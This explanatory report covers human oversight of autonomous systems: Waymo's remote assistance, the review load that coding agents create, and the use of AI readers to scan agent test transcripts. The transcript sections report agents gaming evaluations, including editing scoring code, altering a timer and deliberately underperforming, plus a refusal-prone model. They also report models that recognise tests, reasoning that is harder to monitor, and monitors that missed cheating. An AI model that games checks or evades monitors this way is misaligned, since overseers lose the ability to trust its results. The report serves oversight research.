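Waymo's strongest argument is its safety record. In a letter, McNamara says that in its first 127 million driverless miles, Waymo had 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers in the same areas. If the cars are that much safer overall, taking them off the road could cause more injuries than it prevents. Waymo also says the school bus fault caused no collisions. In 2025, the certification company TÜV SÜD audited the remote assistance program, spending several days at one site, and found that it followed the industry's recommended practice.

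Waymo made a similar argument when the district asked it to stop driving for about four hours each morning and afternoon while school buses were running. According to Pickford, the company disagreed with the district's assessment of the risk. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo also thought it had fixed the problem. Atlanta's schools made a similar request, according to Education Week (2026).

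The crash record is good evidence about ordinary driving but weak evidence about driving near school buses. NHTSA counts 36 children killed by other vehicles near school buses in the United States from 2014 to 2023, or fewer than four a year. A fleet of a few thousand cars could drive much less safely around school buses than people do and still go years without killing a child. Violations around school buses are more common than deaths, so they can reveal a problem sooner.

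Waymo and Koopman disagree about whether Waymo's cars commit more school bus violations than human drivers. Waymo says it aims to do better than people around school buses, while Koopman roughly estimates that it did perhaps ten times worse. A proper comparison requires the number of times Waymo's cars met a stopped bus. NHTSA asked for this number in its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), along with an account of how Waymo first learned of each incident and what remote assistants did.

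Markey's office found no federal standards for remote assistance. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* reports that Markey asked NHTSA to investigate the companies' practices and was preparing legislation. The NTSB had not determined the cause of the Austin incidents when it published its preliminary account. It plans to issue safety recommendations, and Koopman expected its final report to take one to two years.

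In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles and that, according to the agency, most of the incidents happened after Waymo had finished installing the update. Most of Austin's tickets came before then, so the agency is presumably also counting other incidents.

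Waymo says it has received no school bus citation since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). That is a clear improvement on the previous autumn, when Austin alone recorded about three violations every two weeks, although schools were closed for part of the period since March and a city whose buses have no cameras will rarely issue a citation.

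## Software agents: reviewers facing more work than they can check

A Waymo car's software decides when to request help, but programmers can choose how often a coding agent must stop for their input. Fewer stops take up less of the programmer's time during the work but leave more to check at the end. As agents write more code and stop less often, more of the checking falls on the person who reviews the finished change.

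### How programmers supervise an agent

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 about what they did before, during and after an agent's work. All used agents at least weekly, and 12 worked at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked.

These developers first set limits, such as a list of things the agent must never delete. They then drafted a plan with the agent and divided the work into small pieces. While the agent worked, they could watch its log and stop it. Afterwards they reviewed the result, often in a display of the changed lines. Many coding tools also use permission prompts, which make the agent wait for approval before it runs a command.

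Developers focused mostly on the plan and the finished code. Few followed an agent's reasoning while it worked, and those who did mostly skimmed it. They were more likely to suspect trouble from an unusually long run. Their tasks were small and finished quickly, so they had little to watch.

A much larger study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), found a similar division of labor. It used software to classify each decision in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it, such as which files to change. Each prompt led to about ten actions on average. A reviewer may therefore see most of the technical decisions for the first time in the finished change.

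### Knowing the code around a change

A change can do exactly what the programmer asked and still be wrong for the program as a whole. It may duplicate existing code or break an assumption in a distant file. Several human reviewers missed Claude Code's caching bug for a similar reason.

People who review an agent's code have to work out how it fits together, which they would have learned by writing it themselves. One developer in the interviews wanted to make a very small change to agent-written code, something like a font size, and spent quite a bit of time working out how the code worked. Developers who ask the agent for a correction may have to review everything again, because it may also have changed other parts of the code. Another developer read and approved every line because colleagues made decisions that relied on someone knowing exactly what the code did. Some developers checked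 much less when they were building prototypes.

Dhanorkar and colleagues found four shortcuts in how developers reviewed finished work:

- They treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the code, the agent's reasons or its summary for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know.

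A reviewer can take the last shortcut even while reading all the code. One developer shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and deciding that the code "looked legit". That review had full coverage but probably a low recognition rate. Another developer gave two agents the same prompt and felt more confident if their answers agreed, although different agents can make the same mistake.

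The shortcut about tests is only as reliable as the tests, as several developers recognized. The fruit fly agent passed its test with data from a single fly. Checking the plan makes some sense because errors often start early. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had Claude annotate 95 failed agent runs on test tasks. The median error occurred 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, the log contained evidence against the error before the run failed, but a reviewer who checked only the plan would miss evidence that appeared later.

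These interviews covered a small sample of experienced people at well-funded companies, and are now more than a year old. They show which shortcuts developers use but not how often each one causes them to miss a fault.

### Twice the output at one company

Programmers usually submit a change as a "pull request", which colleagues can comment on, approve or reject before someone merges it into the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. Output roughly doubled by the tenth month. The researchers attribute a gain of about 1.5 times to individual developers' use of AI, and can't tell how much of the rest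 came from AI.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The company also had more active developers, so for every 100 pull requests before, there were 310 afterwards. Among these, the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99, and the number with a written human comment rose from 39 to about 65. People did more reviewing in total, but the number of pull requests grew faster.

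The number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so each had about twice the load. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month and approved roughly twice as many without comment. A silent approval can follow a careful reading, so this doesn't prove that the extra reviews were shallow. But the median pull request had also grown from 35 to 61 lines, so reviewers seem unlikely to have found time to read twice as many with the same care.

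Reviewers were short of attention for all code, and they don't seem to have been especially lax with AI-written code. After allowing for size, author and month, pull requests labeled as AI-written were about as likely as others to get a human review. They received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to merge after the first review.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public projects from 224 organizations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests without traceable AI use. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with traceable AI use, but the gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the figures by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may have caused it.

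### What reverts can measure

At the company He and colleagues studied, reverts, which are changes that undo earlier ones, fell slightly as a share of all pull requests. One might expect that share to rise if weaker review were letting many more bad changes through. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. The researchers consider this evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems fair, but it is much weaker evidence that quality stayed the same.

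A fault leads to a revert only if somebody notices it, traces it to a change, and decides to undo that change instead of repairing it. If 4% of changes are faulty and people revert half of those, the revert rate is 2%. If the faulty share rises to 6% but people revert only a third of those, the rate is still 2%. People who understand less of the code might well find fewer faults, and undoing a change gets harder once other code depends on it.

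At April 2026 levels of AI use, the company's developers were making 2.6 times as many bug fixes as before, compared with 2.1 times as many new features. The extra fixes may have repaired old faults that nobody previously had time for, or new ones in AI-written code. The researchers couldn't tell which, because they had no records of the original problems. They also had no data on serious failures in use or on how hard the code had become to maintain.

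The company could test review better by taking a random sample of merged changes, including ones that no person had reviewed, and having engineers who know the code examine them thoroughly. This would take some of the engineers' already scarce time, but a few dozen changes a month might be enough to show whether many faults were being missed in silent approvals.

### Agents that stop after a few steps

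An organization can also limit how much work accumulates between checks. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed practitioners between April and November 2025, focusing on 86 agent systems in use or in pilots in fields including finance, technology and health care. Of the 60 respondents who answered a question about autonomy, 68% said their agent ran at most ten steps before a person stepped in, and 47% said it ran fewer than five.

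Teams said they kept runs short partly because the tasks were difficult, the agents' planning was unpredictable and the agents took a long time. Most of the teams interviewed also had no set of test questions with known answers. One team, whose agents helped clinicians get approval from insurers, might learn of a mistake only through a financial loss or a delay for a patient. Programmers get quicker feedback from compilers and tests.

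The survey also found that 74% of teams used human evaluation. Pan and colleagues describe this as relying primarily on people, but respondents could choose several methods, and 52% also had a language model judge the outputs. Only 31 people answered the question, so the 74% figure would have a margin of error of about 15 points even if they were a random sample. The result is good evidence that human checking was common in 2025, but it doesn't reliably show the exact share now.

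Short runs make each check easier but increase the number of checks. An agent that needs 100 steps for a task and stops after every ten will interrupt someone about ten times. If each interruption takes three minutes, a figure invented for illustration, the task takes half an hour of that person's time. Some teams reduced the time spent on review by having a model rate its confidence in each output, then sending an expert only the doubtful outputs and a random sample of the rest.

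### Review as a measured cost

In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) present a method for calculating how much of this selective review an agent needs. They look for the policy that requires the least review for the agent and its reviewers together to reach a chosen reliability. They tested the method on audits of clinical records, not on software. Sixteen AI systems each examined 750 cases and answered questions such as whether a patient had developed a kidney injury after a scan.

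Each system output a confidence level with every answer. Answers above a threshold were accepted without review, and the rest went to a hypothetical human reviewer whom the researchers assumed to be right 90% of the time. The researchers chose each system's threshold using half of the cases, aiming for 81% reliability to leave a margin. They then used the other half to check, with 95% confidence, whether reliability was at least 76%.

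Without help, GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. To meet the 76% target, reviewers had to check 39.2% of GPT-5.4's answers but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's, a difference of 96 reviews per 1,000 cases.

The difference comes from how well each system's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. Let $a$ be the system's accuracy without help, $e$ the share of answers that people review, $w$ the share of those reviewed answers that were wrong, and $h$ the reviewer's chance of getting the right answer. In the reviewed cases, accuracy changes from $1-w$ to $h$, so overall reliability is

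$$R=a+e\,(w+h-1),$$

and the share that people must review to reach a target $R$ is

$$e=\frac{R-a}{w+h-1}.$$

Suppose two systems are each right 73% of the time, the target is 81%, and reviewers are right 90% of the time. If confidence carried no information about errors, 27% of the reviewed answers would be wrong, as in the whole set, and people would have to review 47% of the answers to reach the target. If confidence identified errors perfectly, they would need to review only 9%. Real systems lie between these extremes. If 37% of the reviewed answers are wrong for one system and 30% for the other, people must review 30% of the first system's answers and 40% of the second's. These values of $w$ are invented, but they give a gap much like the measured one, even though the two systems are equally accurate.

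Both systems finished above the 76% target, Sonnet 5 at 85.6% and GPT-5.4 at 82.8%, so the review percentages don't reflect exactly equal results. A system's stated confidence may also take only a few values, which limits the choice of threshold. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 were equally accurate in the first half of the cases, and Qwen's confidence predicted its errors better than MiniMax's did. Yet Qwen needed 61.9% review and MiniMax only 33.9%, because Qwen's nearest available threshold overshot the target by 11 points.

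The assumption about reviewers' accuracy matters even more. If they are right 80% of the time rather than 90%, the share of answers they must review in the example rises from 30% to 47% for the system with the better signal, and from 40% to 80% for the other. The true figures would be higher, because the additional answers reviewed are less likely to be wrong. Reviewers may well do worse than 90% on the cases that are hardest for an AI system, especially after seeing its answer.

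A software team could use the same formula to decide which changes need human review, but it would first have to find a signal that predicts faulty changes. It would also need to measure review work in hours, since one change may take a minute to review and another an afternoon.

### Whether supervising agents wears people down

The formula holds the reviewer's skill constant, but Mitchell and colleagues argue that using agents reduces that skill, much as Bainbridge argued about automated plants. They add that users lose track of what the agent is doing, and that beginners who delegate from the start may never acquire the skill.

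They suggest that this could become a feedback loop. A tired user approves plans quickly, and a developer who treats approval as a sign of success may train the next version on those approvals. The system could then learn to write confident, easily skimmed summaries that get approved, which would make careful checking even less likely. Thumbs-up ratings may have encouraged flattery in GPT-4o in a similar way. For agents, however, the loop is a hypothesis that nobody has yet measured in operation.

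The evidence for lasting loss of skill comes mostly from other kinds of automation and AI use, such as the disputed study of doctors performing colonoscopies. For coding agents, Mitchell and colleagues rely largely on interviews and developers' own accounts. To the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, they reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorize as they happen. That difference is real, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt.

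Their remedies include having reviewers record their own view before they see the agent's, giving them regular work without AI, and assigning review to someone who doesn't benefit from approval. They also propose planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether reviewers catch them. Unlike revert counts or approval rates, this would measure the recognition rate directly. They warn that employers could also use such tests as surveillance.

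### The case for fewer interruptions

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of permission prompts with 1,053 paid testers. The company's research vendor replaced the command in one of each tester's prompts with an obviously dangerous one. Only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which supports the worry about approval fatigue, at least within a session.

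Anthropic concluded that it should replace most of the prompts with an automated check. In "auto mode", this check examines each action and blocks those that seem destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. The check blocked 89% of the commands in the study, missing 116. The testers had refused six of those 116, so requiring approval from both the testers and the check would have raised the share blocked only to 89.6%. In August 2026 the company began making auto mode the default in Claude Code.

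The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. But ordinary users also approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of these prompts probably concern harmless commands, so the high approval rate does not by itself show carelessness. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents, which suggests that they pay more attention when a decision needs their judgment.

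Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker because users chose their own mode and another model graded the harm. The company also has a commercial interest in longer runs, although it advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

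Experienced users seem to prefer intervening to approving. New users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's report on another Anthropic study. Blockchain News reports that this share exceeds 40% by 750 sessions, while the share of turns that users interrupt rises from about 5% to 9%. Perhaps experienced users have learned when to step in, which would count against the idea that use simply wears people down. But if they also give Claude longer tasks, each turn contains more that could go wrong, and they may be interrupting less often per action.

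Better agents may reduce the need for supervision as well. In Anthropic's study of 400,000 sessions, the share spent mainly on fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% between October 2025 and April 2026. Knowledge of the task still helped. Novices succeeded, with firm evidence such as passing tests, in 15% of sessions, compared with 28–33% for users at intermediate level or above. If a working knowledge brings most of the benefit, more people could supervise agents competently. However, Claude judged both the users' expertise and their success from the same transcripts, and code that passes tests can still contain faults that only an expert would recognize.

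Some companies want to remove people from code review. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) quotes the instructions StrongDM gives its agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." Developers in the same study said AI review improved quality and speed, but those who used it did not report less difficulty keeping up with the volume of reviews.

The automated check in auto mode does not fill that gap, because it looks for dangerous actions, not code that is wrong for the program. Auto mode may also add to the reviewers' work, since Anthropic reports that business customers who use it produce about 25% more pull requests. At Adobe and the driverless vehicle company Nuro, agents work without step-by-step approval, and engineers receive the finished changes for review.

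## Reading transcripts: experts, AI readers and the division of work

Organizations that test agents for safety face the same kind of problem as companies whose agents write more code than people can review. One round of tests can produce thousands of transcripts, many dozens of pages long, and the people who know agents well can read only a small sample. Evaluators have therefore developed a method in which experts work out what to look for and AI systems search for it in the remaining transcripts. Nearly all the published evidence on this method comes from test runs, not deployed systems.

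### Faults that a score hides

An agent test usually ends in a pass or a fail. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that a good score justifies deployment only if it reflects real ability, the ability carries over to real use, and the agent did nothing dangerous during the test. They read hundreds of logs closely and compared their findings with other evaluators' reports. The table gives examples of what log readers have found.

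| Fault | Example | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Broken task | A scoring bug in a set of software tasks | 16% too low for Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Refusal | An agent declined to attempt a hacking exercise | Too low if the agent could have done it |
| Shortcut | An agent asked to fix a bug found the corrected code in the project's history | Too high |
| False report of success | An agent changed the evaluation code to report success | Too high |

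Broken tasks can be very common. In the τ-Bench Airline test, an agent acts as an airline's customer service representative and another model plays the customer. Kirgis and colleagues looked first at tasks that almost every agent failed and tasks that more capable agents failed more often than weaker ones, since either pattern suggests a problem with the task. They concluded that 25 of the 50 tasks were faulty. Nine had expected answers that conflicted with the airline's written policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors.

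The researchers scored each of 13 models by the share of tasks it could be expected to get right five times in a row. Excluding the faulty tasks raised the average from 20.8% to 40.0%. Both averages amount to about 10 tasks (10.4 of 50 and 10 of 25), so the models almost never passed the faulty tasks consistently.

The logs also showed a difference between Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo, which had similar scores. In 13 of the sound tasks, the customer pressed for something the policy forbade. GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely as Gemini 2.5 Flash to allow it, which would matter a lot to an airline.

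Kirgis and colleagues agree only in theory that evaluators should simply write better tests. Like Mitchell and colleagues, they doubt that anyone can foresee everything an agent will do.

### 6,390 attempts at hacking exercises

In *Assuring Agent Safety Evaluations by Analysing Transcripts* (2025), the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) examined 6,390 transcripts from nine models that each tried 71 exercises ten times. In each exercise, the agent had to get past a computer's security to find a hidden string of text. If each transcript had 10,000 words, reading them all at 240 words a minute would take about 4,400 hours, or roughly two and a half years of full-time work.

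The team first read a sample of failed attempts at ten exercises. One model, which the institute calls B4, kept refusing to do the task. Other models tried for a while, then stopped to ask for help or summarize their progress. The models also had recognizable habits: one wrote emotional resignation letters, including one that began "My dearest friend", another switched back and forth between approaches, and a third repeated the same tool calls.

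After a person noticed B4's refusals in a small sample, the team used software to count messages across the whole set. About 30% of B4's transcripts were around 800 messages long, and in these, 95% of the model's messages were variants of the same apologetic refusal. B4 usually entered this refusal in the tool for submitting answers, which it used 60,000 times in 710 attempts. Its score was therefore weak evidence of whether it could do the exercises it had refused.

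Finally, the team searched for specific features. A standard refusal sentence appeared in 30% of B4's transcripts and 10% of those from B5, a newer model. A warning about the developer's usage policy appeared in 31% of B5's transcripts. The team also had GPT-4.1 check individual messages for statements such as "The task can't be solved with the information provided." Checking 90 of the longest transcripts for one such statement cost about £30. At that price, checking all 6,390 transcripts would cost about £2,100 per statement, far less than paying experts to read them.

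GPT-4.1 flagged almost nothing in B5's messages, despite the policy warnings that the keyword search had found. The two results may be compatible, because GPT-4.1 checked only a subset of the exercises and more than three quarters of B5's messages had no commentary to read. But a team that relied on the AI reader alone could have missed the problem.

The study was exploratory. The team had no strict protocol for the manual reading and only spot-checked GPT-4.1's results. They also couldn't tell whether B4 would have solved more exercises if it had stopped refusing.

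### From an expert's observation to a scanner

UK AISI later worked with Meridian Labs to build Inspect Scout, a free tool that runs "scanners" on thousands of transcripts in parallel. Each scanner checks for one pattern and can be a keyword search or a set of instructions for an AI reader. Docent, from the research group Transluce, also helps researchers search and summarize transcripts, and Kirgis and colleagues used it in their airline study.

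Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, describe a method that draws on the experience of several evaluators. After choosing a broad question and organizing the logs, a team works roughly as follows:

1. **Read a sample.** Some transcripts should be random and others chosen because they look odd, such as a success after suspiciously few steps or a failure on an easy task by an agent that solved harder ones.
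2. **Name a pattern.** "Why did the agent fail?" becomes something that a reader can look for, such as a refusal.
3. **Write the instructions.** They define each category, give examples of what does and doesn't belong in it, and tell the AI reader to cite the relevant passage.
4. **Compare the results with human labels.** The sample should include transcripts that the scanner did not flag, because otherwise nobody will find out what it misses.
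5. **Run the scanner on everything.** The team can then count how often the pattern occurs and whether it predicts failure.

Dubois and colleagues demonstrate this on another set of hacking exercises, where scores were unexpectedly low. They read some of the failures and noticed refusals, so they searched for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". The search missed refusals that were worded differently. They then wrote instructions for an AI reader to grade each transcript using four categories, from no refusal to a persistent refusal to attempt the task. In early trials, the AI reader sometimes carried on with the hacking exercise instead of grading the transcript, so they had to explain its task more clearly.

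Comparing the results with human labels also improved the definition. Some agents had abandoned an exercise by claiming that it was unsolvable or that the computer was broken, and the researchers decided to count this as an indirect refusal.

The method needs experts mainly at the beginning, but it still needs them afterwards. Dubois and colleagues advise repeating the comparison whenever the AI reader changes. A new version of the watched agent may also refuse in a new way, as happened with the keyword search, so somebody should read a fresh sample after an update.

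### How often AI readers are right

The refusal scanner had an F1 score of 0.998 on 400 transcripts. F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and its maximum is 1. But refusals are fairly easy to recognize, a single researcher supplied the labels, and other results are less impressive.

| AI reader | What it looked for | Real cases caught | Sound cases wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's best monitor | Bypassing a task's rules | 87% | 5% |
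| METR's best monitor | Deliberate underperformance | 78% | 5% |
| GPT-5, airline study | Faulty tasks | 92% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline study | Faulty tasks | 96% | 36% |

The top two rows come from MALT, a dataset of 10,919 agent transcripts published in 2025 by METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models. People reviewed 2,690 of the transcripts and found the behavior METR was looking for in 1,676. METR presumed that the 8,229 transcripts people did not review were harmless, but estimated that 6% of those labels, or about 490, were wrong.

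Most of the bad behavior in MALT was staged. In 1,505 runs, METR told the model to misbehave, for example by sabotaging its own work. In its searches, METR found only 103 unprompted examples of agents trying to bypass or ignore a task's rules. One agent, asked to make a training program run faster, submitted the original model instead of training a new one. METR warns that the staged examples are often obvious, so its monitors may do worse on real cases.

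METR chose a 5% false alarm rate because its staff could check about that many false alarms during an evaluation. Suppose an agent breaks the rules in 1% of 10,000 runs. The monitor would catch 87 of the 100 real cases and wrongly flag 495 of the other runs. At half an hour each, checking all 582 flagged runs would take 291 hours, compared with 5,000 hours to read every run. The remaining 9,418 runs would go unchecked, including 13 real cases.

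The AI readers would have saved less work in the airline study. Together, GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 flagged 39 of the 50 tasks, so a person who checked every flag could have skipped only 11. Some of their apparent errors may have been reasonable. Amazon researchers who examined the same tasks agreed with Kirgis and colleagues on 41 of the 50, only one more than Sonnet 4.5 did. Amazon's list also included three tasks that both AI readers flagged but Kirgis and colleagues considered sound.

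An AI reader's accuracy depends partly on the information it gets. *Cheating on AI Agent Evaluations* (2025), from CAISI, the AI testing center at NIST, reports that CAISI's AI readers often mistook legitimate solutions to hacking exercises for cheating. The agent has to find hidden text that can be in many odd places, so an unusual route may be the correct one. The readers became significantly more reliable when they also received the intended solution, although CAISI doesn't give a figure. They also needed to be told whether the agent had succeeded, because they struggled to infer this from the transcript. Context seems to have helped similarly when Opus 4.7 found Claude Code's caching bug.

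### Unnamed patterns and shared blind spots

A scanner for refusals will miss even an obvious shortcut. CAISI reduced this problem by deliberately flagging too much on the first pass. For example, it asked AI readers to flag any internet search, or any successful solution that differed from the intended one. People then reviewed the flags and refined the instructions. This approach can reveal kinds of cheating that nobody has named, but it produces more false alarms. Dubois and colleagues suggest adding an "other" category for anything odd that fits none of the definitions.

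Gaube and colleagues note that some warning signs appear only in aggregate or are spread across a system's components. Neither approach helps much with these. According to METR, deliberate underperformance may be one such case because it could look just like the work of a weaker model. Detecting it may require comparing results across many tasks.

People therefore still need to read some transcripts that no scanner has selected. Finding rare faults this way is slow. In the example of 10,000 runs, a reader who took a random 500 of the unflagged ones would have about a 50% chance of including at least one of the 13 missed cases. At half an hour each, that would take 250 hours, nearly as long as checking all the flags. Such a sample is more useful for finding a common pattern that nobody has thought of, like B4's refusals, than for finding every instance of a rare one.

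AI readers can also miss a pattern they were told to look for. In one MALT run, an agent had to make a program faster but instead altered the clock that measured its speed. The AI reader, o4-mini, gave the run a suspicion score of 0 out of 10 and wrote in its explanation that the agent had not tampered with timers. An expert who read only that explanation would have had no reason to suspect the tampering.

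A more capable reader might have caught this, but some errors could persist because the reader resembles the model it monitors. Dubois and colleagues cite research showing that AI graders sometimes favor their own outputs or those of similar models. An agent's excuse for a shortcut may therefore convince a reader from the same model family. Using several readers, as CAISI does, helps only with errors they don't share. If two readers each miss 13% of cases, both will miss the same case about 2% of the time if their errors are independent, but 13% of the time if their errors always coincide.

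The airline study weakly suggests that AI readers share errors. GPT-5 wrongly flagged 12 of the 25 sound tasks and Sonnet 4.5 wrongly flagged 9. If their errors had been independent, both models would have flagged about four of the same tasks, but they shared at least six. The difference is small enough to be chance, and these were false alarms rather than missed faults. But the models came from different developers, so using readers from two companies may not be enough to avoid shared errors. Keyword searches, message counts and human readers tend to fail in different ways.

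### From test runs to deployed systems

Deployed agents are in some respects easy to monitor. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) notes that they produce extensive logs and can be monitored continuously, whereas continuous monitoring of human workers would be neither practical nor socially acceptable. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic reports that it has begun to publish measurements of how well it oversees agents' actions on its own systems.

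But AI readers will probably be less accurate in real use than in tests. A test comes with a score and often an intended solution, and having that information made CAISI's AI readers more reliable. In real use both are usually missing, so an AI reader would need to understand the task itself, as the fruit fly researchers did.

Faults may also be much rarer in deployment. METR says the number of examples of a behavior in MALT does not indicate how common that behavior is. If the fault rate in the earlier example fell from 1% to 0.01%, only about one flag in 575 would be correct with the same monitor. Reviewers might then grow careless, as many users of permission prompts do.

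The faults that matter in real use also differ from those that matter in testing. A refusal can ruin a test result without anyone noticing, but a user sees it immediately. Shortcuts and false reports of success matter more in real use because a satisfied user may not notice the fault. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that evaluators ask deployers which failures to look for, since deployers know their customers, industry and regulations best. Deployers may also be free to read their own logs, as Stella Laurenzo's team did with Claude Code, when privacy rules keep the developer from reading them.

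### A proposal to employ a thousand readers

*A proposal for a highly effective AI safety org*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes relying much more on people by paying about 1,000 of them to read transcripts that a very sensitive AI monitor has flagged, including transcripts from reinforcement learning. The readers would not need to be experts, since the post assumes they would recognize only 15% of real incidents. It estimates that for $5 million a month, the organization could review an entire training run by a leading developer and catch about 15 serious incidents.

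The figures don't quite add up. The post assumes that training produces $10^{13}$ tokens a month, that the monitor flags one in a thousand, and that a person can read $10^6$ tokens a month attentively. The number of readers needed is then

$$\frac{10^{13}\times 10^{-3}}{10^{6}}=10{,}000.$$

At $5,000 a month each, 10,000 people would cost $50 million a month. The post also mentions a tenfold speedup from a tool like Docent, and if that multiplies the million tokens each person would otherwise cover in a month, 1,000 people are enough. Each would then cover ten million tokens a month, or about 7.5 million words. Reading them at 240 words a minute would take about 520 hours, so someone working 160 hours a month would have to skip more than two thirds of the text, which may be sensible.

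At a hypothetical price of 10 cents per million tokens, running the monitor once over each month's $10^{13}$ tokens would add $1 million a month.

The estimate of 15 incidents assumes that one transcript in ten million contains a serious incident and that readers catch 15% of these. A billion transcripts, averaging 10,000 tokens each, would then contain 100 incidents. If transcripts averaged 100,000 tokens, there would be only 100 million of them, and readers would catch one or two incidents a month. Both estimates assume that the monitor flags every incident.

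By the post's figures, a reader would see 1,000 flagged transcripts a month but a real incident only once every ten months, and would recognize one about every five and a half years. That falls far short of the practice Kahneman and Klein consider necessary for skilled intuition. The organization could plant known incidents among the transcripts to train and test its readers, as Mitchell and colleagues suggest for people who supervise agents. It would also need experts to check the readers' reports. If each reader wrongly reported one transcript in a thousand, the experts would receive about 1,000 false reports a month and 15 real ones.

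The post proposes employing people mainly because they might catch things monitors miss. But if they read only flagged transcripts, they can correct an AI reader's judgment on those but won't see what it failed to flag. In the discussion, the proposal's author also suggested reading an occasional random transcript, which would help more with common faults than with incidents as rare as one in ten million.

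Commenters also objected that developers would worry about leaks of their training methods, and the author admits that access to transcripts is the main obstacle. Readers could receive short, redacted excerpts, but redaction may remove the context needed to recognize an incident. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal systems and data, though placing a few specialists inside a company is much easier than sharing transcripts with 1,000 people.

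Another commenter argued that developers would end up selecting models whose faults were less visible. Someone replied that this is true of any monitoring, and that faults nobody looks for already go unseen. This seems a sound defense of reading transcripts, but the danger of selecting for hidden faults grows if developers also use the readers' findings to train the model.

A smaller version would be easier to justify. The post describes a possible start with about 100 people and with tests of dangerous capabilities, where serious faults may be more common than in ordinary training. These readers could also look for new patterns to turn into scanners, which would be a better use of their time than searching for one incident in ten million.

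### If transcripts become less informative

All these methods assume that a transcript shows enough of what an agent is doing. This may not remain true, according to *Loss of Oversight*, a 2026 report for UK AISI by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues. They interviewed 25 experts from AI developers, governments, nonprofits and universities, reviewed the research, and concluded that the foundations of current oversight are likely to erode unless developers intervene effectively.

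UK AISI's summary, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, says that existing oversight methods largely work well for today's systems, but lists more than twenty ways they could become less effective. One is that models increasingly recognize tests, which makes test transcripts a poorer guide to how they behave in real use. Future models might also do more reasoning internally instead of writing it out. Experts disagreed about whether such models would become dominant, and about whether watching an agent's actions would be enough to prevent harm if they did.

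The loss would affect some kinds of monitoring more than others. When METR hid the models' written reasoning, its monitors became noticeably worse at detecting deliberate underperformance but detected rule-breaking about as well as before. METR had few examples of rule-breaking with visible reasoning, but the result makes sense, because monitors can still see the code when an agent cheats in it.

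Models' reasoning already seems to be getting harder to read. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Partly because of these changes, Anthropic's interpretability team is now working on monitors that examine a model's internal activity directly.

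One method translates that activity into text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use two language models. The first turns a list of numbers from inside the watched model, $h$, into a written description, $V(h)$. The second sees only the description and tries to recover the numbers:

$$h\;\longrightarrow\;V(h)\;\longrightarrow\;R(V(h))\approx h.$$

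Training rewards the pair for making the recovered numbers $R(V(h))$ close to the original ones, so the description has to contain information about the model's internal state. Anthropic used the method before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't mention this in its output. Someone reading the transcript would have had no direct evidence of that belief.

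The training does not directly require the descriptions to be accurate or understandable to people. A description could help the second model recover the numbers and still mislead a human reader, so the researchers checked their findings on Opus 4.6 with independent methods. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that such tools were becoming the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs in production, but were not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. These tools also produce more text to read, and an expert who knows what Claude's transcripts normally look like would have to learn the same about these descriptions.

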